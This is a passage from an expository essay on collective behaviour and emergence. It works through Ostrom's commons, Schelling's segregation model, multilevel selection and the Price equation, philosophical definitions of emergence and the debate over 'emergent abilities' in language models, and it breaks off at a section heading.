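Hardin was mainly concerned with population growth, and he argued that society should restrict people's freedom to have children. He also argued more generally that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A lone settler who dumps waste in a river may harm nobody, but the same act in a city is intolerable. On the model pasture, adding a cow raises the total value by 59 when there are already 20 cows, but lowers it by 61 when there are already 80.

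### Commons that lasted

Hardin thought that private property could protect a pasture, and that air and water would need coercive laws or taxes. But he assumed that the pasture was open to all and that its users made no rules of their own. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had made and maintained rules, in some cases for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. According to the reference article *Tragedy of the commons*, this work earned Ostrom the 2009 Nobel prize in economics.

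She found eight conditions that the lasting commons tended to meet. It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow for repeat offenders. There is a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities let the users organise themselves. In larger systems, small local groups work within bigger ones.

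The model pasture shows why monitoring is important. If nine herders keep to five cows each, the tenth does best with 27 or 28, which are worth 756 in total, compared with 250 for five. Each of the other herds falls in value from 250 to 140. The more the rest hold back, the more a cheat can gain. Even if the others always caught the offender, a fine would have to exceed 506 to deter someone who cared only about money. Yet the first fines in Ostrom's cases were often very small. She thought many people would follow a rule as long as they could see others following it, so monitors reassure honest people as well as catching cheats.

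Ostrom also described commons that failed. Because she looked for long-lasting ones to study, we cannot infer from her cases how often communities succeed. They do show that Hardin was wrong to treat ruin as inevitable without private ownership or state coercion. His argument still applies where the people involved are strangers and too numerous to make and enforce a rule, as with much pollution.

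### Schelling's neighbours

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked how much separation can arise when people have only mild preferences about their neighbours. He arranged 35 stars and 35 zeros, representing two kinds of people, in a random line. Each person wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to be of their own kind. Anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. At first 26 people were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moves everyone was satisfied, but the line now consisted of six blocks of like people, with an average length of 12. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were of their own kind, although people had asked for only half.

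A smaller version, with twelve people sitting round a table, is easy to follow by hand. The people alternate between X and O, and each wants at least two of their four nearest neighbours, two on each side, to be the same kind as themselves. Everyone has exactly two, so everyone is content. Then one X leaves and the others close the gap. In the table below, the first and last people in each row sit next to each other.

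| Stage | Seating | Discontented |
|---|---|---|
| One X has left | O X O X O X O X O X O | 2 |
| After two moves | O O X X O X O X X O O | 4 |
| After five moves | O O O X X X X X O O O | 0 |

The departure leaves the first and last X with only one similar neighbour each. Both move inwards, past two people, to the nearest place that suits them. Their moves leave four others dissatisfied. One X changes places with the X beside it, which leaves the pattern unchanged, and then the two Os left in the middle move outwards past two Xs each. All the Os now sit together, and so do all the Xs. On average, 73 per cent of a person's four neighbours are the same kind, although everyone had been content with 50 per cent.

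Schelling got similar results on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 people and the rest of the squares empty. Each person wanted at least half of their neighbours on the surrounding squares to be like them. The average share of similar neighbours rose from about half to about 80 per cent. The groups separated regardless of who moved first, although the exact pattern varied.

One cannot infer what people want from a segregated map of where they live. Concluding that they must want segregation would commit the fallacy of division, and concluding that their preferences must be mild would be just as mistaken. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of people by income, and said that on grounds of civil rights and social equity individual choice might deserve only third place behind these. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes, calls the model extremely beautiful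 but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America began.

Later simulations found that large-scale separation can appear once people want just about a third of their neighbours to be like them. Proofs came more slowly. H. Peyton Young was the first to analyse a version of the model mathematically, in 1998. According to Hayes (2013), it long remained uncertain whether the process always settles down, despite dozens of computer variants.

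Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008) studied American census data from 1970 to 2000 and found that in most cities, white residents left much faster once a neighbourhood's minority share passed a point somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent. This supports Schelling's idea of tipping, in which some departures cause others. But people who leave at 5 or 20 per cent are far less tolerant than those in his model, who were content when half their neighbours belonged to the other group. Tipping seems real, but it remains unproven that mild preferences were enough to cause segregation in American cities.

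### How the models compare

Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) gives a simple example of what these models share. Each driver passing an accident slows down for ten seconds to look, and the resulting queue delays everyone by ten minutes. Nearly all of a driver's delay is caused by the people ahead, and the driver's own look delays the people behind. The commuter on the shortcut, the herder with a sixth cow and the person who changes seats also don't account for an effect on others. None of them needs to be malicious or mistaken about their own interests.

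Every driver in the Braess network and every herder on the pasture ends up worse off by the measure they care about, so both models show a clear reversal between levels. In Schelling's model everyone ends up content, so the result counts as a reversal only by some further measure. For example, 30 of the 70 people on Schelling's line have no neighbours of the other kind, which is a loss if they would also like a few. Another possible measure is the harm to society from separate schools or unequal services, but the model includes neither.

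How much a person's best choice depends on what others do also varies. In the 4,000-driver network, the shortcut is best whatever the other drivers do. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many firms adopt the same accurate screening tool and may make worse choices as a group, is a similar case. On the pasture, adding cows is more profitable when others hold back. This is somewhat like the bar-attendance game, which later researchers have used to study groups of AI agents, where an empty bar attracts customers.

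Drivers who promise to avoid the shortcut, or herders who promise to keep five cows, each gain by breaking the promise, so someone has to watch or charge them. The alternating seats at Schelling's table were already an equilibrium, so nobody had to enforce them, and they lasted until one person went home.

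## 1970 to 2010: selection within groups and between groups

A bird that calls out when it sees a hawk helps its flock but may draw the hawk to itself. It does worse than birds that stay silent, just as a herder who keeps fewer cows does worse than neighbours who keep more. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, so this behaviour ought to disappear. Many biologists in the early twentieth century didn't see this as a problem, because they assumed that selection works for the good of the species. By the 1960s that assumption looked wrong, and two explanations competed to replace it. Under kin selection, helping spreads because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry the same genes. Under group selection, it spreads because groups with many helpers outgrow groups with few.

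In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes a population, and in 1972 he extended it to groups. The extended equation separates how much a trait loses within groups from how much it gains because some groups grow faster than others. Biologists call this approach multilevel selection.

### The two-level Price equation

A model population consists of equal-sized groups, each a mixture of cooperators, who help their group at some disadvantage to themselves, and defectors, who don't. The share of cooperators in a group is p, and Δp is the change in that share over one generation. The group's relative fitness, w, is its average number of offspring per member divided by the average for the whole population, so w averages 1 across all groups.

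After one generation, a group's weight in the population is proportional to w, and its share of cooperators is p + Δp. If E stands for the average over groups, the new overall share is E(wp) + E(wΔp). The old share was E(p), so the change is E(wp) − E(p) + E(wΔp). Because E(w) is 1, E(wp) − E(p) is the same as E(wp) − E(w)E(p), which is the covariance of w and p, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. This gives the form that Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, uses for levels of selection:

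total change = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

In the Price equation, the covariance is the between-group term, which is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The other term is the within-group term, which is negative when cooperators decline relative to defectors in their own groups.

Suppose there are two groups of ten.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
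| Offspring per cooperator | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Offspring per defector | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 24 of 31 (77%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 26 of 45 (58%) |

Defectors have more offspring than cooperators in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls in each group. Their overall share still rises from 50 to 58 per cent, because most cooperators live in the group that grows faster. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined population.

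The equation gives the same result. Each group's relative fitness is its average offspring divided by the overall average of 2.25, which is 3.1/2.25 = 1.378 for group A and 1.4/2.25 = 0.622 for group B. The between-group term is (1.378 × 0.8 + 0.622 × 0.2)/2 − 0.5, or +0.113. The within-group term is (1.378 × −0.026 + 0.622 × −0.057)/2, or −0.036. They add up to +0.078, the rise of 7.8 percentage points from 50 to 57.8.

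These figures would follow if each cooperator gave every member of its group, including itself, a third of an extra offspring, and gave up half an offspring to do so. A cooperator in group A who became a defector would regain the half but lose a third, a net gain of one sixth. The other nine members would lose a third each, or 3 offspring in total. Defecting therefore benefits the defector but harms the group by reducing its total offspring.

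The cooperators' advantage would not last if the groups stayed apart. If the help each member receives continues to depend on the share of cooperators in its group, the overall share of cooperators rises to 67 per cent by the third generation and then falls. By then nearly everyone descends from group A, where the cooperators' share falls in every generation. For cooperators to keep gaining, the groups have to keep breaking up and forming new ones that differ from each other.

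### The same numbers from a different cause

Price's equation takes the numbers of offspring as given and divides up the change they produce. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it a mathematical identity and not a prediction. It therefore holds for any population, regardless of why some groups do better.

Suppose cooperators help nobody and each lose half an offspring, but group A lives on better land, which gives everyone there two more offspring than in group B. The figures in the table and both terms of the equation stay the same, so the between-group term is still +0.113, even though cooperation did not cause it. Finding out whether cooperation or land caused the difference between the groups would require swapping their land or moving some cooperators between them.

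The best-known case of Simpson's paradox resembles the version with better land. In the early 1970s the graduate school of the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, according to *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* (2017). The apparent bias disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Some biologists have compared altruism to this case. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, thinks the analogy is poor, because altruism makes groups of altruists do better, whereas the women did not cause the low admission rates.

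Even when the land is the same everywhere, the between-group term can be positive though no member of a group affects any other. Suppose fast runners have three offspring and slow runners two, whichever group they live in. A group with a larger share of fast runners then has more offspring per member. Contextual analysis avoids this problem by testing whether the make-up of the group affects an individual's fitness once the individual's own trait has been taken into account. In the runners' case it does not. Gardner objects that this method still treats individuals as the things being selected, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense. Biologists can therefore agree on how many offspring each individual had and still disagree about whether any group selection took place.

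### Hens selected by the cage

A farmer who breeds from the best layer in each cage may be choosing the bird that does the most harm to the others. In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir selected White Leghorns by the cage instead (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). He housed hens with the same father together, and kept or rejected each family as a whole according to how it performed.

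In the second generation, 68 per cent of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 per cent did, about the same as in an unselected line whose hens lived one to a cage (9.1 per cent). The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of this increase came from hens living longer, as average survival rose from 169 days to 348. At the old laying rate of 52 per cent a day, 348 days would yield about 181 eggs. The laying rate also rose, to 68 per cent. Muir thought the selected hens might no longer need their beaks trimmed, a common precaution against injuries from pecking.

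The improvement was surprisingly fast, with most of the change in survival coming by the third generation. But the comparison line was unselected, so these figures don't show what selecting individual birds would have achieved in the same cages. Two other experiments compared group and individual selection directly. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014) reports that Wade bred flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and Goodnight bred plants for leaf area. In both experiments, selecting whole groups worked but selecting individuals did not.

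### Bacteria that share a signal

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested the paradox with two engineered strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers make a signal molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters. Nonproducers have the same resistance gene but do not make the signal. The producers also glow green, so a machine can count them.

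The researchers mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to only producers, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Nonproducers grew faster than producers in every mixture. But the mixtures that started with more producers ended up much larger, and the correlation between starting share and final size was 0.988. When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained both strains, the producers' overall share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials.

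Here the differences in growth were caused by the make-up of the groups, because the researchers had set each culture's make-up and treated all the cultures alike. They also noted that the effect would disappear if the cultures grew until they could grow no further, because one that began with 20 per cent producers would end up about as large as one that began with 80 per cent. The between-group term would then shrink to almost nothing, while the producers' share would still fall within each culture.

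A final experiment examined how groups come to differ. The researchers diluted a mixture so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only two or three cells on average. They let the cells grow, exposed them to the antibiotic, pooled them and started again. In five rounds, the producers rose from 10 per cent of the population to more than 95 per cent.

The starting share of producers varied between wells by chance. If half the cells in a mixture are producers, a well that starts with two cells has a 1 in 4 chance of getting only producers and a 1 in 4 chance of getting none. The standard deviation of the starting share, which is the typical distance from 50 per cent, is about 35 percentage points for these wells and 3.5 points for wells that start with 200 cells. The 200-cell wells are nearly identical, so selection between them has little to act on.

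In this experiment people did the diluting and pooling, so it doesn't show whether anything similar happens in nature. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017) partly answers that question, using engineered bacteria whose groups came to differ through their own growth and collapse.

### Is group selection the same thing as kin selection?

Muir's cage-mates shared a father, so his result is also what kin selection would lead one to expect. W. D. Hamilton's rule for kin selection, from 1964, is that a helpful act spreads if −c + br is greater than zero. Here c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to others, and r is their relatedness to the helper. For full siblings r is a half and for first cousins an eighth. This is the arithmetic behind a remark by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, which *Social Diversification Driven by Mobile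 Genetic Elements* (2023) recounts, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. (Strictly, those numbers only break even.)

In the modern theory, r is a statistical measure of how much more likely a carrier of a gene is than a non-carrier to have other carriers as companions. In the two groups of ten, 64 per cent of an average cooperator's companions are cooperators, compared with 36 per cent of a defector's, so r is about 0.29. Under the rule of thirds and halves, a helper loses one sixth of an offspring and the other nine members gain 3 in total. Hamilton's rule then gives −0.17 + 3 × 0.29 = 0.7, which is the difference between the average cooperator's 2.6 offspring and the average defector's 1.9. Multiplying this difference by the variance of the trait, 0.25, and dividing by the average of 2.25 offspring again gives 7.8 percentage points.

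Both methods explain the same rise. The group method divides it into a gain of 11.3 points between groups and a loss of 3.6 within them, while the kin method divides it into a gain of 9.6 points from having helpful companions and a loss of 1.9 from helping others. Gardner concludes from this equivalence that the decades of argument were "largely over nothing".

van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, disagrees. He argues that some group selection is not kin selection, and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of change wrong. Much depends on whether the effects of helping add up. Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, so that r is zero. Cooperating costs one offspring and brings three, but only if the partner cooperates too. Cooperators then do worse than defectors when they make up less than a third of the population and better when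 they make up more. A biologist who measured the cost while cooperators were rare, and treated it as fixed, would wrongly predict that they could never spread.

A defender of Hamilton's rule can re-estimate the cost in each generation. When half the population cooperates, the estimated cost is −0.5, and the rule again gives the right direction. But the cost then changes sign as the population changes, so it no longer depends on the behaviour alone. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, instead proposes a family of equations, one for each way that fitness might depend on behaviour. A commentary on that paper, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), points out that his method, like the older one, doesn't predict the outcome of selection, because both need that outcome as an input.

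The dispute has also been about which theory is more useful. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that inclusive fitness, Hamilton's way of adding up an individual's effects on itself and its relatives, explained little about the evolution of social behaviour. One reply had 137 signatures (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*). Critics of inclusive fitness said that when relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which insects evolve sterile workers. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since b and c are the only terms left to vary. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, attribute the latest objections to misunderstanding.

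Gardner seems right about the bookkeeping, at least where effects add up, as in the two groups of ten. Counting offspring can't favour one division over the other there, because both use the same count. But whether relatives help each other more is an empirical question, and the evidence on it is good. Simonet and McNally (2021), in *Kin selection explains the evolution of cooperation in the gut microbiota*, found that relatedness predicts how many genes for cooperation a species carries, across the whole range of bacteria in the human gut. Whether a group's make-up affects its members is also an empirical question, and the hens and the bacteria suggest that it can matter a great deal.

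Selection between groups also doesn't guarantee that groups will work well as units. Gardner showed in 2015 that selection can be relied on to improve group fitness only if there is practically no selection within groups. This could happen if the members are genetically identical or if something suppresses competition among them. Most flocks and herds don't meet this condition, but the cells of an animal's body come close.

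### Cells that die and cells that don't

In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers kill themselves, and the fingers separate. Each of these cells loses its chance to survive and leave descendants, but the organism functions better. Selection can favour this sacrifice because all the cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, apart from new mutations. Their relatedness is therefore 1, so Hamilton's rule requires only that the benefit exceed the cost.

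Some microbes also die in ways that help their neighbours. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) applies the Price equation to such bacteria. The gain between groups outweighed the loss within them only when groups started from fewer than about 1.5 cells on average. Starting a body from a single cell is an extreme version of starting a well with two or three.

Cancer is the reverse of programmed cell death, and cancer cells often have mutations that disable programmed cell death. A mutant cell that keeps dividing while its neighbours only replace themselves has about a billion descendants after thirty doublings. The mutation spreads within the body but threatens the organism's survival. Many biologists describe this as selection within the body working against selection between bodies.

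Gardner disputes that description. A tumour's cells normally leave no descendants once the patient dies, so they gain nothing over the long run that matters in evolution. The objection is a good reason to state a time span along with the measure, since a cancer cell's success lasts only as long as the body does. But the organism is still harmed, and the mutant cells still outnumber their neighbours in the meantime. One facial cancer in Tasmanian devils spreads when the animals bite each other, so its cells can outlive any particular host. Gardner thinks it makes more sense to treat that tumour as a parasite, perhaps even a separate species, than as part of the devil's body.

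## 1997 to 2026: defining and measuring emergence

Simon and Anderson showed that wholes often need concepts of their own, but neither gave a definition of emergence that anyone could apply case by case. Philosophers have since supplied many. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, finds a "bewildering variety" of them, often incompatible with one another. Most share two vague conditions that Bedau (1997) set out in *Weak Emergence*: an emergent phenomenon depends on the processes beneath it and is in some way autonomous from them. Philosophers disagree mostly about what "autonomous" means. Weak emergence requires only that the whole's behaviour be laborious to derive from the parts, whereas strong emergence requires that the derivation be impossible.

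### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It is a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. The only rules are that, at every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

Some patterns are easy to follow by hand. In a vertical line of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right have three each, so they come alive. The line is now horizontal, and at the next step it becomes vertical again. The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

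The R pentomino also starts with five cells, but it spreads irregularly, leaving debris and sending out gliders. The only known way to tell whether it will grow forever is to apply the rule repeatedly. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it follows from the rule and the starting conditions but can be derived only by simulating every step. The definition is meant to depend on which derivations exist, not on human ability, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the 1,103 steps.

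In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes grids that have no weak emergence. In one, a dead cell comes alive if it has any living neighbour, and living cells never die. A single living cell becomes a square of 9, then of 25, and after t steps there are (2t + 1)² living cells. The formula gives the number at the millionth step as quickly as at the second. None of a circle's points has a shape, but the circle isn't weakly emergent either, because anyone who knows that the points are equally far from a centre can tell at once that they form a circle.

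Showing that no shortcut exists is much harder. Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can work as a computer, so no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But this doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular pattern, such as the R pentomino. Bedau himself accepts that some properties are harder to derive without simulation than others.

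Averaging is a shortcut that treats each cell's neighbours as alive or dead independently of one another, and it fails badly in the Game of Life. It predicts that a board with 37 per cent of its cells alive will stay at 37 per cent, but boards that start at random end up at about 3 per cent because living cells occur in clusters. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) reports a similar failure. Its macro models could reproduce the grid's behaviour once they were fitted to simulation results, but a model built up from the cells could not predict it. The title's term, "strong emergence", seems too strong, because running the rule still gives the right answer and only the approximation failed.

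### Does the word explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people call intelligence "emergent" as though that explained it, even though the word doesn't help them predict anything new. He suggested deleting the word to see what is lost. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" seems to tell us no more than "intelligence is a product of neurons firing". If "emergent" only means that something arises from its parts, it applies to everything larger than a quark.

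Bedau's definition answers the last point, since it rules out the circle, the growing square and anything else with a short derivation. It also means that anyone who wants to know what a weakly emergent system will do has to run it or simulate it. But Yudkowsky is right that the label is not an explanation. Calling a traffic jam weakly emergent indicates how hard it is to predict, but explaining the jam requires describing how drivers who follow too closely each brake harder than the car in front.

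Sometimes the explanation does belong at the level of the whole. Bedau imagines two patterns in the Game of Life that each send out six evenly spaced gliders. One is an irregular mess that happens to do this, and only the history of its individual cells explains why. The other is a glider gun, a pattern that produces a new glider every 46 steps. Anyone who recognises the gun can predict that it will produce a seventh glider, and that a gun made of different cells would do the same. Bedau's everyday example is a transit strike that puts too many cars on the road and makes a whole office late. Other cars would have caused the same jam, so the density of traffic explains the lateness better than a list of which car blocked which.

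### Strong emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from lower-level truths. This is close to Broad's 1925 test. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level rules. This is looser than Bedau's definition because it depends on the observer's expectations. For example, Chalmers counts the glider as weakly emergent, although its movement takes only four steps to work out.

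Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Many philosophers reject both arguments. They say that a scientist who then saw red would only be learning a familiar fact in a new way, and that being able to imagine something does not make it possible.

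The rest of Chalmers's view, which matters more for traffic and markets, is that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics. On this view, explaining a market crash requires no new law of nature, even if the crash surprises everyone.

Bedau uses "strong" differently, for wholes with causal powers that act on their parts but do not come from them. He finds such powers "uncomfortably like magic". He also thinks science has no use for them, since philosophers who defend them keep citing the same few decades-old papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry. These objections have less force against Chalmers, because consciousness could be impossible to deduce from the brain and still have no effect on it.

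### The exclusion argument

Downward causation occurs when a whole affects its own parts. The best-known argument against it is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which usually concerns the mind. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) states the problem as four claims that cannot all be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* lists which philosophers reject each claim.

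| Claim | In Anna's case | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental properties are distinct from physical ones, though the physical ones necessitate them | Her thirst is not the same thing as a state of her brain | Reductionists |
| Every event has a complete physical explanation | Nerve signals fully explain why her arm moves | Interactionist dualists |
| Mental properties explain some events | Her arm moves because she is thirsty | Epiphenomenalists |
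| An event with one complete explanation has no other | If nerve signals fully explain the movement, thirst does not | Compatibilists |

The fourth claim needs the most defence. A death can have two complete causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit the heart at the same moment, but such coincidences are rare. If thirst were a second complete cause of Anna's movement, every deliberate act would involve one.

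In *Making Sense of Emergence?*, Kim also asks whether downward causation is circular, since a whole that exists only because of its parts would have to change the conditions that produce it. Bedau answers that the effect comes after the cause. When a glider gun fires across an empty part of the grid, a cell in the gliders' path is alive for 4 steps, dead for 42, then alive again. The gun causes this pattern, but it does not alter the cells that made up the gun when it fired. Shoemaker (2002), in *Kim on Emergence*, agrees that downward causation over time is unproblematic.

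Bedau answers the exclusion problem by arguing that the gun and its cells are not competing causes, because the gun consists of those cells. Similarly, when a wave knocks down a sandcastle, both the wave and the water move each grain of sand, because the wave is just the water moving. This answer works for weakly emergent things, but only because Bedau gives up the first claim in the table, so anyone who thinks that thirst is something over and above the brain can't use it.

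Compatibilists need a different reply, and many now rely on interventionism, a theory of causation. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second while everything else in the causal model stays fixed. Nobody could change Anna's thirst while holding her whole brain fixed, so thirst and the brain state that necessitates it do not belong in the same model. Each can be a cause in its own model. Weslake concludes that the best version of interventionism makes the fourth claim false, but in a way that exposes a weakness in the theory.

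The argument is the biggest problem for people who think wholes have new powers of their own. They have to deny that physics is complete, and there is little evidence that it is incomplete. Chalmers thinks quantum measurement would be the most likely place to find such powers, but he leaves the question open.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed in 2013 that we could measure whether the macro level does more causal work than the micro level. Their measure is effective information. An experimenter puts a system into each of its n states equally often and records which state comes next. If p(i→j) is the chance that state i leads to state j, and q(j) is the average of those chances over all the starting states, then

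EI = (1/n) × the sum over all i and j of p(i→j) log₂ [p(i→j)/q(j)]

The result, in bits, is high when different starting states reliably lead to different outcomes.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to A, B or C, each with a chance of 1/3. From D it stays at D. Averaged over the four starting states, the chance of being in any given state after one step is 1/4. Starting from A, B or C therefore gives log₂ (4/3), or 0.415 bits, of information about the next state, and starting from D gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

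Grouping A, B and C into a single state leaves the system with two states, and it always stays in the one where it starts. Each start gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher, and Hoel calls this causal emergence. The fine description distinguishes between A, B and C, but which of the three the system is in doesn't affect what happens next.

Critics say that the gain comes from how the experimenter chooses the starting states. In the fine description, the experimenter starts the system in D a quarter of the time. In the coarse one, the experimenter starts it in D half the time, because D is one of only two states. If we use the second set of weights for the fine description as well (1/6 each for A, B and C, and 1/2 for D), every start gives exactly 1 bit, and the advantage of the macro level disappears. If we use the first set for both, both descriptions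 give 0.81 bits. Grouping states can never increase the information when the weights are the same, by a general theorem in information theory.

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee made this objection in 2022, arguing that the equal weights are not part of the system itself. They also pointed out that an intervention on a group of states can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two kinds with opposite associations with heart disease, so the expected result of raising it by 10 depends on which kind is raised.

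Hoel had partly anticipated the first objection. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), he compared a system to a communication channel, and a coarse description to a code that lets the sender use the channel's full capacity. The comparison is helpful, but the capacity belongs to the channel. The four-state system can already carry 1 bit, as the second set of weights shows. Effective information therefore seems good for finding the description that wastes the fewest distinctions, but it doesn't show that the whole has causal powers its parts lack.

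Later versions are meant to depend less on such choices. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel reported in 2022 that the macro level could also score higher than the micro level on more than a dozen other measures of causation. A method that Jiang Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 avoids choosing a grouping in advance. It uses the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, which indicate how many distinctions between states remain after one step. For the four-state system, the singular values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so two states are enough. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel divides a system's causal workings among several levels instead of looking for a single best one, as he had before.

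In 2020, Fernando Rosas and colleagues instead asked whether the whole predicts the future in a way that no part does by itself. They can calculate this from ordinary observations, without choosing interventions. In one of their examples, each bit in a row looks random by itself, but whether the number of 1s is odd or even tends to stay the same over time.

### A constraint that no part shows

In *A Mathematical Theory of Strong Emergence Using Multiscale Variety*, Bar-Yam (2004) had already used odd and even numbers to show how a property of a whole can be invisible in its parts. Three lights can each be on or off, but the number that are on must be odd. Four arrangements are possible: the first light alone, the second alone, the third alone, or all three. If these are equally likely, each light is on half the time, and each pair of lights shows all four of its combinations equally often.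 Checking the lights singly and then in pairs would therefore not reveal the rule, although any two lights determine the third.

Bar-Yam measures this with multiscale variety, V(k), the amount of information in a system that involves at least k of its parts.

| Three lights | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd number on | 2 | 2 | −1 |

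V(1) is the total information, which is 2 bits under the odd-number rule because any two lights determine the third. No information belongs to one light alone, so V(2) is also 2. The negative number arises because any two lights are unrelated until the third is known. Once it is known, each of the two determines the other, so they share 1 bit. The three pairs therefore have 3 bits between them, but the total is only 2, so the amount shared by all three must be −1. Each row of the table adds up to 3, the number of lights, so the rows differ only in how the information is spread across scales.

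He calls this strong emergence because the rule is not in the parts or in relations between pairs of them. It isn't strong in Chalmers's sense, because anyone who can see all three lights can count them.

Bar-Yam's examples from ordinary life include a household where someone has to take out the garbage and an organisation with a fixed budget. Any department may get an increase, but only if another accepts a cut. A manager who watches one department will see some requests succeed and similar ones fail for no visible reason. The budget is a less extreme case than the lights, because part of the constraint is visible in large subsets of departments. For example, if every change is an increase or a cut of the same size, no more than half the departments can get an increase.

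### "Emergent abilities" in language models

In research on language models, "emergent" has come to describe a difference between small and large systems, whereas the other definitions compare a whole with its own parts. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of their examples, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

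Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. A model produces text in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a few digits. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model with 80 per cent accuracy per token and independent errors gets the whole answer right about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

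| Accuracy per token | Ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the first column looks like a sudden leap in the second. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

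The reply shows that a jump in the score does not prove a jump inside the model. The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a person who needs the exact total will care about the second column. The scoring also does not explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even with scores that give partial credit, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

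Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, the complexity scientists whose test for emergence requires a coarser description that still predicts a system's behaviour, reviewed this debate in 2025. They think a claim of emergence would need evidence that the model has come to organise its task around a few simpler variables, and that a sudden or surprising improvement is not enough. They also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less and which a longer list of solved tasks would not establish.

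### What a reversal between levels needs

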